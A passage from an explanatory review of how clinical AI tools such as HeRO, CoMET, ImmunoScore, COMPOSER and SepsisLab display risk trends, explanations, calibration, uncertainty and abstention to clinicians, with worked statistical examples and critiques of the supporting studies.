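- low variability from beat to beat
- sample asymmetry, which rises when slow beats stray further from the median than fast ones do
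- sample entropy, which measures how irregular the sequence is

A logistic regression turns these into a risk of sepsis within 24 hours, and the screen shows that risk as a multiple:

HeRO score = this infant's estimated risk / the average infant's risk

The score is a multiple of the average risk, so if the average risk were 1%, a score of 3 would mean a 3% risk. It is easily misread as a probability or a level of illness. *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis* adds that gestational age strongly influences how well high and low values predict sepsis, so clinicians may need to respond differently to the same score in a baby born at 25 weeks and one born at 30.

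*Mortality Reduction by Heart Rate Characteristic Monitoring in Very Low Birth Weight Neonates* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) tested whether showing the score to staff helps. The trial randomised 3,003 infants in nine neonatal intensive care units to have their monitoring either shown to staff or hidden from them.

*Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival for very low birth weight infants* reports that 8.1% of infants died in the group with the display, against 10.2% in the group without it. The hazard ratio was 0.78, meaning a death rate about 22% lower with the display. The difference of 2.1 percentage points is one fewer death for every 48 infants monitored, the figure Medical News Today reports. However, death was a secondary outcome. The primary outcome, days alive and off a ventilator, did not improve by a statistically significant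 amount. The monitor's manufacturer and the US National Institutes of Health co-sponsored the trial.

The fall in deaths after infection was larger, from 19.6% to 11.8%. That comparison is less reliable than the one covering all infants because it includes only those in whom staff found an infection. A rising score may have prompted more blood tests, which would have detected milder infections and lowered the death rate in this group without preventing any deaths.

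*The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine originated in the neonatal ICU*, written by the trial's investigators, states that the only intervention was displaying the changing risk to staff. The monitor sent no alerts, set no thresholds, required no action and gave no reasons for the risk score. This is fairly strong evidence that a display can help patients without explaining anything.

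It is weaker evidence for showing trends, because the researchers compared a score with no score and had no group in which staff saw only the latest number. There is still a good argument for showing the trend. Fairchild, Schelonka and colleagues (2013), in *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial*, note that abnormal heart-rate patterns wax and wane in the early stages of this kind of infection. A doctor who checked only the current score on the morning round could find it normal a few hours after it had peaked.

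A score trend gives no reasons, so it can hardly be unfaithful in the way a factor list can, but it also doesn't help a nurse work out why the score rose. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring in the neonatal intensive care unit* lists temperature, electrolytes and lack of oxygen among the influences on the heart's rhythm, and describes the use of heart-rate variability to monitor pain. The nurse has to examine the baby to find the cause, and that examination may well be how the display saved lives.

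### CoMET's moving risk path

CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories) extends the idea to older children and adults. It plots each patient as a comet on two axes of risk, with the head marking the current estimate and the tail tracing its recent path. A comet moving up and away from the corner is easy to spot when the others on the ward are staying in place.

*Predictive analytics characterize cardiovascular function and outcomes following cardiac surgery* describes a version for a children's cardiac intensive care unit. In this version, the two coordinates summarise more than three dozen variables, including continuous waveforms, vital signs sampled every two seconds, laboratory values and the child's age. Random forests recalculate the risks every 15 minutes. Staff can't tell from the comet's path whether a new blood result or a change in breathing moved it.

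*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a randomised trial on an 85-bed heart floor at the University of Virginia. The researchers grouped the rooms into 14 clusters of about six beds each and assigned each cluster to either the CoMET display or usual care. They planned to redraw the assignments every two months so that no cluster would keep the display throughout. Randomisation began in January 2021, and the plan allowed for 10,424 admissions over 20 months.

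The main outcome was hours free of serious deterioration in the first 21 days, with a maximum of 504. Serious deterioration meant death, cardiac arrest, or emergency intubation, surgery or transfer to intensive care. A patient who needed an emergency transfer in hour 26 would score 25, and one who died would score 0.

Besides seeing the display, staff in the display group had help from research coordinators, who brought up the comets on ward rounds, discussed the trends and answered questions. Nurses recorded the scores with the vital signs. A guideline suggested that a nurse assess any patient whose score had risen by 2 or more within three hours, and consider calling a doctor or nurse practitioner, but the trial did not require any particular treatment. The researchers expected two or three such rises per ward per day, or about one per nurse every three shifts, which is a light load compared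 with most alert systems.

The trial therefore tests the whole package, so its result can't be credited to the drawing alone. The guideline is also based on change, regardless of level. A patient who goes from 1 to 3 in two hours meets it, while one who has been at 5 since yesterday does not. That suits a ward where staff already know about the patient at 5. It works less well for a nurse who has just come on shift, unless she looks at the comet's position as well as its tail.

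*Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display in a pediatric intensive care unit*, by Spaeder, Lee and colleagues, compared cardiac arrests in a children's unit before and after CoMET's introduction. Arrests became less frequent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Staff restored a pulse in a larger share of arrests after the introduction. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in the unit could explain either result. Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions supplies the software to the university free of charge.

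Staff may also overlook a score. In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact* (2024), 12 clinicians worked through simulated sepsis cases in a mock patient record that included an early-warning score. They reasoned from the clinical data and did not mention the score until an interviewer asked about it. They suggested showing the score's trend in the individual record and the scores themselves in lists of many patients, where they could help staff decide whom to see first. These findings are tentative because the study was small and used simulated cases.

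### Trends of the signals behind the score

A view can also plot the inputs behind an alert. HeartLogic, a heart-failure index that Boston Scientific builds into some of its implanted defibrillators, combines sensor measurements of heart sounds, breathing, the electrical impedance of the chest (which falls as fluid collects in the lungs), heart rate at night and physical activity. The device updates the index daily and sends an alert when the index crosses a threshold. Clinic staff can then open a chart for each sensor.

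Such charts show the kind of trajectory that the cardiologist in the study by Haas and colleagues wanted to see. If impedance has been falling for two weeks while breathing has quickened, staff can reasonably suspect fluid build-up and phone the patient to ask about swollen ankles. If only activity has dropped, the cause may be unrelated to the heart, such as a bad knee.

The charts summarize the evidence but don't show how much each sensor contributed to the index, and readers are likely to assume that the steepest curve contributed most. Suppose an index adds 10 points for each unit of heart-sound strength and 1 point for each extra breath a minute. If heart sounds rise from 1.0 to 1.8 and breathing from 16 to 20, heart sounds add 8 points and breathing adds 4. On charts that run from 0 to 2 for heart sounds and from 0 to 20 for breathing, the heart-sound curve climbs by 40% of the panel's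 height and the breathing curve by 20%, which happens to match their relative contributions. If the heart-sound chart instead runs from 0 to 10, its curve climbs by only 8%, and breathing looks like the main cause even though the index hasn't changed.

Designers of prototype screens for eCART, a score for the risk of deterioration in hospital, asked experienced critical-care doctors and nurses what they would want to see. The screens combined the score with vital signs and laboratory results. The clinicians wanted to know whether the score was rising or falling, and one clinician would give less attention to a high but falling score than to a lower but rising one. They also wanted to see easily how old the data were, for example by having laboratory results more than a day old greyed out. The preferred time span varied with the job. Someone in intensive care might want to see three days of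 data, while someone in an emergency department needs a much shorter view.

Greying out old results is a small change that would address a real weakness in factor lists. A clinician who saw a grey lactate value would know that the score might reflect the patient's condition yesterday. We can't tell from the interviews whether she would make better decisions, because nobody used the prototypes to treat patients. Some participants also doubted that the score would account for what they had just done, such as giving fluids. A trend can at least show whether the score changes afterwards.

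Charts of a score's inputs can create false confidence when the score largely restates one of them. Critics raise this concern about the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure. When the score and pressure lines move together, they look like two sources that agree, but both may reflect the same pressure measurement.

### Heatmaps over the signal

Heatmaps are meant to show directly how the model uses the signal. The software gives each moment of the signal an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to the prediction, and colours the trace by that number. One way to compute the attribution is to blank out a short stretch, run the model again and record how far the score falls. If blanking out the fourth second of an ECG cuts the score for an irregular rhythm from 0.9 to 0.5, that second gets a strong colour, while the seventh stays pale if blanking it out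 leaves the score at 0.9.

A heatmap shows where to look but not what the model detected there. Colour over one heartbeat could reflect its shape, its timing or a burst of noise that coincided with it, and clinicians will tend to see the feature they know from their own training. Blanking also produces a signal unlike anything in the model's training data, so the blank itself may cause part of the drop in score. Separate tests are needed to establish whether heatmaps match the model. Barnett and colleagues object in general to explanations added after a model is trained, arguing that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model and recording.

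The method is similar for a table of vital signs, with one coloured cell for each measurement in each hour. One prototype predicts whether an intensive-care patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour, using ten measurements over the previous six hours. Its heatmap shows each value in a cell coloured by its SHAP contribution. In an online survey of 206 clinicians, about 55% preferred this heatmap to a bar chart and a force plot (a row of arrows that push the score up or down). But respondents scored 76% on questions about the heatmap, against 90% for the bar chart and 92% for the force plot. A manufacturer that relied on clinicians' preferences would therefore have chosen the format they understood least, although respondents saw each format briefly and practice might close the gap.

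### Matching the signal to past cases

ProtoPMed-EEG, a research system from Barnett and colleagues, explains a result by showing similar recordings from earlier patients. It classifies a 50-second stretch of EEG as seizure, one of four other potentially harmful patterns, or "other". The researchers used 50,697 recordings from 2,711 intensive-care patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, about half for training and half for testing.

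A neural network first turns each 10-second piece of the recording into 255 numbers, which makes 1,275 for the whole stretch. The system compares these with the numbers for 45 prototypes, which are real recordings that at least 20 raters had labelled. Thirty of the prototypes are typical examples, five for each category. The other 15 fall between two categories, one for each possible pair, because many EEGs are genuinely ambiguous. The similarity s to a prototype depends on the angle θ between the two sets of numbers:

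s = 64 × cos θ

Similarity scores range from 0 for unrelated sets to 64 for identical ones. For each category, the system multiplies each similarity score by the prototype's weight for that category and adds up the results. At the start of training, a typical seizure prototype has a weight of +1 for seizure and −1 for every other category, so a recording that resembles it gets a higher total for seizure and lower totals for the rest. Training adjusts these weights. The system converts the totals to probabilities, which are its prediction.

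The matched cases are therefore part of the calculation. Unlike SHAP values, the similarities and weights are the numbers the model adds up. Barnett and colleagues claim "perfect fidelity" on this basis.

The claim is right for the last step, with two qualifications. The full screen shows only three prototypes at a time, but the other 42 also affect the totals. More importantly, the step from waveform to 1,275 numbers is as opaque as in any neural network. The researchers acknowledge that a clinician still has to infer which qualities, such as the height of the waves or the distance between peaks, made two recordings count as similar. The clinician may infer the wrong ones even when the display correctly reports that two EEGs are similar.

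The eight readers who got 47% right unaided also sorted the same 100 recordings with help from the system. The two sessions were two weeks apart, and the order varied. With help they got 71% right, and all eight improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. They took an average of 32 seconds per recording with help, up from 25 without it.

This large gain can't be attributed to the matched cases. The study screen showed one similar recording beside a bar chart of the predicted probabilities, and no group saw the bar chart without the similar recording. Readers who ignored the match and chose the tallest bar could have improved just as much. One participant commented that the system seemed to struggle most with finding comparable EEGs.

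Practice may also account for some of the improvement. Five of the eight did the unaided session first, and they gained 27 points on average, compared with 20 for the three who started with help. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance.

The test set also inflated everyone's scores, because all six categories were equally common in it and so one recording in six was a seizure. In the hospital's much larger test data, seizures were rare enough that the PPV per recording, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was only about 0.25. An alert built on this system would often be wrong, and staff would then see a real seizure from an earlier patient beside the false alert. Participants in the study did not routinely have to reject false alerts supported by such persuasive examples.

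### What a history view can hide

Designers make choices about smoothing, scale and time span before a clinician sees anything, and each can separate the picture from the alert.

Smoothing makes a jumpy line readable by replacing each point with an average of recent ones. Suppose the alert threshold is 3, and an hourly score stays at 1, then jumps to 4 and remains there. A device that applies the threshold to the raw score alerts immediately. If its screen plots a six-hour average, the line is at 1.5 when the alert sounds and doesn't reach 3 until three hours later. A nurse would reasonably conclude that the device had malfunctioned. The intubation prototype similarly reduces frequent measurements to hourly medians, so a five-minute collapse in blood pressure could be missing from both the model's inputs and the display.

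The vertical scale matters just as much. A rise of 2 points, enough to call for a nurse's assessment under the CoMET guideline, takes up 40% of the height of a chart that runs from 0 to 5 but only 10% of one that runs from 0 to 20. Charts that rescale automatically are worse, because trivial fluctuations fill the panel on a quiet day and become too small to see after one large spike.

ProtoPMed-EEG displays different time spans from the one its model uses. The model reads 50 seconds of EEG, but the full screen shows only 10 seconds of waveform. If the decisive activity lies in the other 40 seconds, the reader sees a waveform that doesn't explain the prediction. Next to the waveform is a ten-minute spectrogram, a chart of how strong the fast and slow waves are over time. It covers far more than the model used, so a clinician may see something convincing there that had no part in the prediction.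 One participant in the study said that the role of the spectrograms wasn't clear.

Software commonly filters out mains hum, muscle noise and the drift caused by a patient's movements before it draws a trace. Readers prefer the filtered trace, but filtering may have removed the only sign that an electrode was loose. Software can also fill in missing measurements. The intubation prototype repeats the last value or inserts the population average, so six identical hourly cells in a row could mean that the patient was stable for six hours or that nobody measured anything after the first. An auditor needs to know which signal the model received, which one the screen showed and how each was processed.

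Waveforms and vital-sign trends can't show an alert's non-physiological inputs. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, describes CONCERN, a deterioration score developed by researchers at Columbia University and other institutions. CONCERN uses how often and at what times nurses assess a patient. The score could rise because a worried nurse had checked on a patient four times since midnight, even though every vital sign had stayed the same. A doctor who opened the waveforms would find nothing wrong and might dismiss the alert without asking the nurse, whose concern was the evidence behind it.

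## Risk scores, confidence displays and abstention

Besides reasons or a waveform, a screen may show a number such as "sepsis risk 30%" or a phrase such as "high confidence". A display like this can refer to any of three things:

- the patient's risk: 30 of every 100 similar patients have sepsis
- the model's uncertainty about that risk: the training data included few similar patients, so the true figure could be 10% or 60%
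- the quality of the inputs: half of the blood tests are missing or a day old

The size of a risk score does not show how reliable it is. An estimate of 50% can be very good, as it is for a coin toss, while an estimate of 2% can be little more than a guess if the patient has had no blood tests. Staff also need to respond differently to a high risk and an unreliable estimate. A high risk is a reason to examine the patient, missing inputs are a reason to order tests, and a poor match between the patient and the model's training data is a reason to give the score less weight.

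### The ImmunoScore's four bands

The FDA's decision summary, as republished by Innolitics, gives the labels for the ImmunoScore's four risk bands and the results for 698 validation patients. Three physicians decided by majority which of these patients had sepsis.

| Band | Score | Label | Patients | With sepsis | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 12.2 | Sepsis unlikely | 232 | 7 (3.0%) | 0.11 |
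| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | Sepsis possible | 157 | 20 (12.7%) | 0.53 |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | Sepsis likely | 276 | 101 (36.6%) | 2.09 |
| Very High | 87.2 to 100 | Sepsis very likely | 33 | 23 (69.7%) | 8.33 |

Nearly two in three patients labelled "sepsis likely" did not have sepsis. The Very High band was the only one in which more than half of patients had it. That band had only 33 patients, so the 95% confidence interval for the proportion with sepsis is wide, from 51% to 84%.

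The labels fit poorly because Prenosis chose the limits between bands for other reasons. It set the lowest limit so that half the training patients without sepsis would score above it, to mimic how often doctors give early antibiotics to such patients. In the validation group, 59% of patients without sepsis scored above it. Prenosis chose the next limit to give the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, and the highest to mark off the top 5% of scores. The High band covers more than half the scale, so a patient with a score of 31 gets the same label as one with a score of 87.

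"Sepsis within 24 hours" also includes sepsis that is already present. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 had developed it before the score came back. Among patients in the High band who did not yet have sepsis, 29 of 204 (14%) developed it within 24 hours. A doctor who reads "sepsis likely" as a forecast will overestimate the risk even more than one who reads it as a diagnosis.

FDA warns that the score is not a probability, so a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. Bhargava and colleagues describe fitting the score to the probability of sepsis, but the validation results show that the warning is needed. If the scores were probabilities, at least 87% of the Very High patients should have had sepsis, and even the upper end of the confidence interval for the observed rate is below that. A doctor who read the 92 on FDA's sample screen as 92% would probably be overestimating the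 risk.

### The same result in another setting

A likelihood ratio describes how much a result should change the estimate of risk. For a band, it is the share of patients with sepsis who fall in the band, divided by the share of patients without sepsis who do. For the Very High band this is (23/151) / (10/547), or 8.33. The ratio multiplies the odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

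In the validation group, 21.6% of patients had sepsis, which is odds of 0.276. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 8.33 gives odds of 2.30, or a risk of about 70%. If only 3% of patients had sepsis, as in the Bayesian Health study, the same calculation would give a risk of about 20%, but the screen would still show "sepsis very likely". A High result would raise the risk from 3% to only about 6%. "Sepsis likely" would mean a risk above 50% only if at least 32% of patients had sepsis, which is close to the share in Prenosis's training data.

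These figures assume that the ratio stays the same across settings, which it may not. Patients without sepsis on a general ward are less ill than those with a suspected infection, so fewer of them would reach the Very High band, which would raise the ratio. Patients in the early stages of sepsis would also reach it less often, which would lower the ratio. Even if the ratio stayed the same, its confidence interval of 4.05 to 17.12 means the risk at 3% prevalence could be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The FDA authorised the device only for patients with suspected sepsis, so a hospital that used it to screen everyone would be relying on an untested estimate.

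### Calibration

A risk score is calibrated if its stated risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a stated risk of 20% have the condition. To check this, an analyst groups patients with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its patients who had the condition. On a chart of stated against observed risk, the groups should lie close to the diagonal.

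Prenosis used a common method called Platt calibration, which fits a logistic regression with the model's raw output s as its only input:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

Changing a moves all the risks up or down, and changing b spreads them out or brings them closer together. Bhargava and colleagues fitted the curve to out-of-bag predictions, in which each patient's score comes only from trees that were not trained on that patient's data. Otherwise the forest would have looked more accurate than it is, and the calibrated risks would have been too extreme.

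The fitted curve depends on the prevalence of sepsis in the training data, which was 32.2%. If only prevalence differs in a new setting, one can correct a stated risk by multiplying its odds by the new prevalence odds and dividing by the old ones. At the validation group's prevalence of 21.6%, a score of 87.2 would become a risk of about 80%, which is within the confidence interval for the Very High band. Lower prevalence may therefore explain much of the gap between the scores and the results. A difference in definitions may explain some of the rest, since a computer program identified sepsis in the training data and physicians identified it in the validation data.

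FDA's authorisation does not allow hospitals to recalibrate the device locally. A hospital could still count how many of its own patients in each risk band have sepsis and give staff those figures.

AUROC does not measure calibration. Halving every risk score would leave the ranking of patients, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Good calibration is not enough on its own either. A model that gave every validation patient the group's average risk of 21.6% would be perfectly calibrated for the group but useless to a doctor. Errors in subgroups can also cancel out. If half the patients were younger, with a true risk of 10%, and half were older, with a true risk of 30%, a model that gave everyone 20% would pass an overall calibration check.

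### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction shows uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels instead of one probability. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, applied the approach to the risk of death from sepsis. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Developers train a model on some patients and hold out n others whose diagnoses they know.
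2. For each held-out patient, they calculate an error, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here α is the error rate they will tolerate.
4. For a new patient, the software tries each label in turn and keeps it if the error would be no larger than the cut-off.

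Suppose nine held-out patients have errors of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.75, and the developers tolerate an error rate of 20%. The cut-off is the eighth-smallest error, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. That error is 0.60, so the software keeps any label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

| Model's probability of sepsis | Labels kept |
|---|---|
| 85% | Sepsis |
| 55% | Sepsis, no sepsis |
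| 10% | No sepsis |

With two labels on the screen, the doctor can see that the model could not separate the possibilities at the chosen error rate.

The method guarantees that the set will contain the correct label for at least 80% of new patients. If a new patient comes from the same population as the nine, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of falling in the first eight. This holds even for a poor model, which returns both labels more often.

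The guarantee is an average over all patients, though, so it can hide failures in the group that matters most. If 3% of patients have sepsis, a device that always returned "no sepsis" would be right for 97% of patients but miss every case. Developers can avoid this by using held-out patients with sepsis to calculate a separate cut-off.

Drift breaks the guarantee because new patients no longer resemble the held-out ones. If a hospital changed its laboratory equipment and 40% of errors then exceeded 0.60, the sets would contain the correct label for only 60% of patients. The screen would still show 80% until someone checked that figure against new diagnoses.

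Repeated measurements on one patient cause a different problem because they aren't independent. A device that makes hourly predictions produces 48 results for one patient in two days, and these resemble one another far more than results from 48 patients would. Developers who held out 960 hours from 20 patients might think they had 960 independent errors when they had the equivalent of little more than 20. They could instead hold out one randomly chosen hour per patient.

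A 90% coverage guarantee would apply to each hourly prediction set, not to a patient's whole stay. If errors were independent, more than 99% of two-day stays would include at least one set that omitted the true outcome. Real errors cluster in particular patients, so fewer stays would be affected, but some patients would have wrong sets for several hours in a row.

### Devices that give no result

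One radiologist in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Some devices do abstain, usually because data are missing. When a doctor orders an ImmunoScore, the screen lists the tests the score still needs. If any of the twelve required inputs is missing after three and a half hours, the screen shows "No Result". FDA's sample screen names urea nitrogen and creatinine as the missing tests, so staff know why there is no score and what to order.

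The software estimates any of the ten optional inputs that are missing, so a missing one never causes an abstention, even though the estimates can move a patient into a lower band. The device checks only whether the twelve required values are present, so a patient who has all of them and a rare illness unlike anything in the training data would get an ordinary-looking score.

Abstentions complicate the accuracy figures because patients without a score are left out. Bhargava and colleagues excluded about 7.2% of potentially eligible patients who lacked the inputs for a score, and these patients were more often inpatients or in intensive care. The share could be higher in practice because the device requires procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, which hospitals don't routinely measure. The researchers measured both from stored blood samples.

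Wearable ECG recorders, including some smartwatches, raise the same problem when they return "inconclusive". Suppose 100 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, each make a recording. The software detects 85, misses 2 and finds 13 inconclusive. Its sensitivity is 98% if the manufacturer leaves out the inconclusive recordings and 85% if it counts them as missed. An auditor needs both figures. The user also needs to know why a recording was inconclusive, because a loose contact calls for another recording, while a rhythm that the software can't classify may call for a doctor.

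### COMPOSER and unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, can also abstain when a patient appears unlike those in its training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how.

COMPOSER first discounts old measurements. Before training adjusts the rate for each measurement, a day-old value counts about 54% as much as a fresh one. A neural network then condenses the patient's data for each hour into 40 numbers. COMPOSER compares these with two reference collections of earlier hours, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each collection, it calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new one. If the share is 0.05 or less for both collections, it labels the hour "indeterminate" and makes no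 prediction.

This conformal method tests whether a patient resembles the reference examples, but it does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. The developers selected those examples for how complete their data were and how well the model had predicted them. "Indeterminate" can therefore mean that the model tends to do badly on such cases, even if they are common. If the developers had chosen the examples at random, the test would have rejected at most about 5% of hours from similar patients. It rejected between 14% and 25% of hours in the six groups studied, which included patients from the hospital where the model was trained.

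Across more than six million hourly predictions, COMPOSER abstained for about 20% of hours without sepsis and 8% of hours with it. In the median group, it abstained for every septic hour in only 1.1% of patients with sepsis. In intensive care at a second hospital, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a simpler neural network.

The reduction in false alarms can't all be attributed to abstention, because the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's other features. The PPV per hourly prediction hardly differed, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network. If the false alarm figures and the PPV count the same alarms, correct alarms must have fallen by almost the same proportion as false ones, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' aim of keeping sensitivity similar.

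### What staff make of silence

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. They suggest sorting these results by cause, so that the device could recommend blood tests when too many values are missing. They also suggest tracking how often the model abstains each week or month. A hospital's safety committee could treat a sudden rise as a sign that the model no longer suits its patients.

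COMPOSER was later used in two emergency departments, where sepsis mortality was lower than expected afterwards. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that nurses received about 235 alerts a month. According to *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, each alert showed the risk score and the main factors behind it. Nurses would not get that information without an alert. Unless the record marked indeterminate hours in some other way, the absence of an alert could mean a low score, an abstention or a broken data feed.

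Staff may well feel reassured when a system shows no alert. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor said she found it reassuring when the software reported an X-ray as normal, because she knew its sensitivity was high. This is a single interview, and an explicit "normal" result is a stronger signal than no alert, but staff could easily apply the same reasoning to both.

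That reasoning is partly sound. In the Bayesian Health study, sepsis was present in at most 0.7% of encounters without a flag, compared with 3% overall. But if a doctor already puts a patient's risk at 30%, the absence of a flag would lower it to about 9% at that study's sensitivity and specificity, and 9% is too high to ignore. If the device raised no flag because it had no data, the risk would still be about 30%. COMPOSER's abstentions fall between these two cases. They were less common in hours with sepsis than in hours without it, so an indeterminate hour was slightly reassuring on average, although nobody should rely on that for an individual patient.

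A missing result can also cause harm when the model does not abstain. Shashikumar and colleagues point out that missing data can produce a low score in a patient without obvious signs of sepsis. A line such as "not scored: no creatinine since Monday" would prevent staff from mistaking missing data for low risk, but it would add another message to a crowded screen. The COMPOSER papers do not establish whether staff would then order the test or ignore the message.

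### SepsisLab

SepsisLab, a research prototype, displays uncertainty and recommends tests to reduce it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues designed it after interviewing six clinicians who had used Epic's sepsis model (*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, 2024). All six had come to ignore that model, and most said its score didn't help them decide what to do next.

SepsisLab plots a patient's predicted risk for the next four hours as a line with a shaded band around it. To calculate the band, the software fills in the missing laboratory values many times with random but plausible numbers and recalculates the risk each time. The more the results vary, the wider the band. For each missing test, the software also samples 500 possible results and measures how much the spread shrinks on average. The screen ranks five tests by this reduction. For example, if the risk had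 a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and knowing the lactate would cut it to 5 while a white cell count would cut it to 10, lactate would rank first. Before ordering a test, a clinician can click on it to preview the narrower band.

Zhang and colleagues tested the recommendations on stored intensive-care records. With all laboratory results removed, the model's AUROC was 0.79. Restoring the 9.6% of results that the software selected raised it to 0.89, close to the 0.90 reached with every result. This is good evidence that the software can find the tests that improve the model's predictions, but those tests may be less useful to a doctor. If the estimated risk is between 60% and 90% and she would give antibiotics anywhere in that range, a test that narrows it won't change her decision.

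The band covers only one kind of uncertainty. It shows how much the missing laboratory values could change the prediction, so an unusual patient with complete results could get a narrow band around a wrong number. The rule for recommending tests uses yet another measure, the entropy of the predicted risk p:

e = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest when the estimated risk is 50%, whatever the reason for that estimate. It is 0.69 for a patient with complete results and an estimated risk of 50%, and 0.20 for a patient with no results and an estimated risk of 5%. The software is therefore more likely to recommend further tests for the first patient, although it has much less information about the second.

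A newer version of COMPOSER also treats closeness to the alert threshold as uncertainty. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) class scores from 0.5 to 0.75 as highly uncertain. For patients in this range, a language model extracts signs and symptoms from the clinical notes, and other software uses them to rank possible diagnoses. The system sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

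In live use, 58.2% of positive results were correct, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and sensitivity was 70.8% for both. Looking for more information near the threshold can evidently be useful, even if "uncertainty" is a loose name for it. But a score above 0.75 still triggers an alert without the patient's notes being read, even if they contain an obvious alternative explanation.

The six clinicians whose interviews had shaped SepsisLab's design tried it for about half an hour on stored cases. They liked it, particularly the recommended tests, although one warned about showing too much information at once. The study didn't measure whether the band changed their decisions or made them more accurate.

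### Does showing uncertainty help?

Recent studies offer little direct evidence that displaying a model's uncertainty helps clinicians decide when to rely on it. One of the closest tests was an experiment on strep throat in telehealth. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that clinicians' average trust was 4.95 for a familiar points score and 4.65 for an AI display that included performance figures. Those performance figures describe the model's general accuracy, not its uncertainty about the individual patient. The AI's recommendations were also always correct, so lower trust could only have been a disadvantage. A fair test has to include wrong recommendations, because the display is meant to help clinicians reject them.

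Shashikumar and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment, in which a message identifying a case as unusual helped users notice and correct a model's mistakes. This supports flagging unfamiliar patients, but it doesn't show that a percentage or a shaded band would have the same effect.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians reached the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy, so they could not reliably tell when it was wrong. The researchers therefore plan to show clinicians how certain the model is, but they have not yet tested this.

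Confidence displays and abstention work only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* offers some encouraging evidence. When endoscopists looking for abnormal tissue in the gullet changed a decision because of wrong AI guidance, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessment was often unstable. A display could have warned them of this instability, but the study did not test one, and a model can also be wrong when its assessment is stable and confident.

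Researchers also need to measure two kinds of mistake, rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice, since a display that makes clinicians more cautious may reduce one and increase the other. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports both for dermatologists. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%) and abandoned it in the other 82. For this group, a display that made doctors more sceptical could prevent at most those 82 errors, while the 1,245 mistakes that the AI could have corrected would remain.

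## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

Clinicians' reactions can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because a plausible but wrong explanation may persuade them as well as a correct one. Researchers have to compare the explanation with the model itself, and there are four main ways to do this.

| Test | What it can prove | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or alter the listed inputs and see whether the score moves | The score depends on those inputs | Unlisted inputs that matter more |
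| Randomise the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes | An explanation that stays the same ignores what the model learned | An explanation that changes but is still wrong |
| Plant a known cause in synthetic data and see whether the method finds it | The method can find causes of that kind | Failures that occur only in real patient data |
| Rerun the method, or compare it with another | The explanation is repeatable | An error that every run or method shares |

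### Removing the listed inputs

If a factor list ranks lactate first, removing lactate should lower the score more than removing a randomly chosen input. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining EEG models, applies this test by masking channels or stretches of signal in order of attribution and recording how quickly the model's confidence falls. It also masks each one separately to check whether larger attributions correspond to larger drops in confidence.

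Two common measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score falls without the inputs the explanation lists, so a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is how much the score falls with only those inputs, so a smaller fall is better.

The two can rank explanations in opposite order. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% score because of a high temperature, low blood pressure and high lactate, and two rival explanations each name one factor.

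| Factor named | Score with only that factor | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 30% | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| Low blood pressure | 10% | 40% | 70 | 40 |

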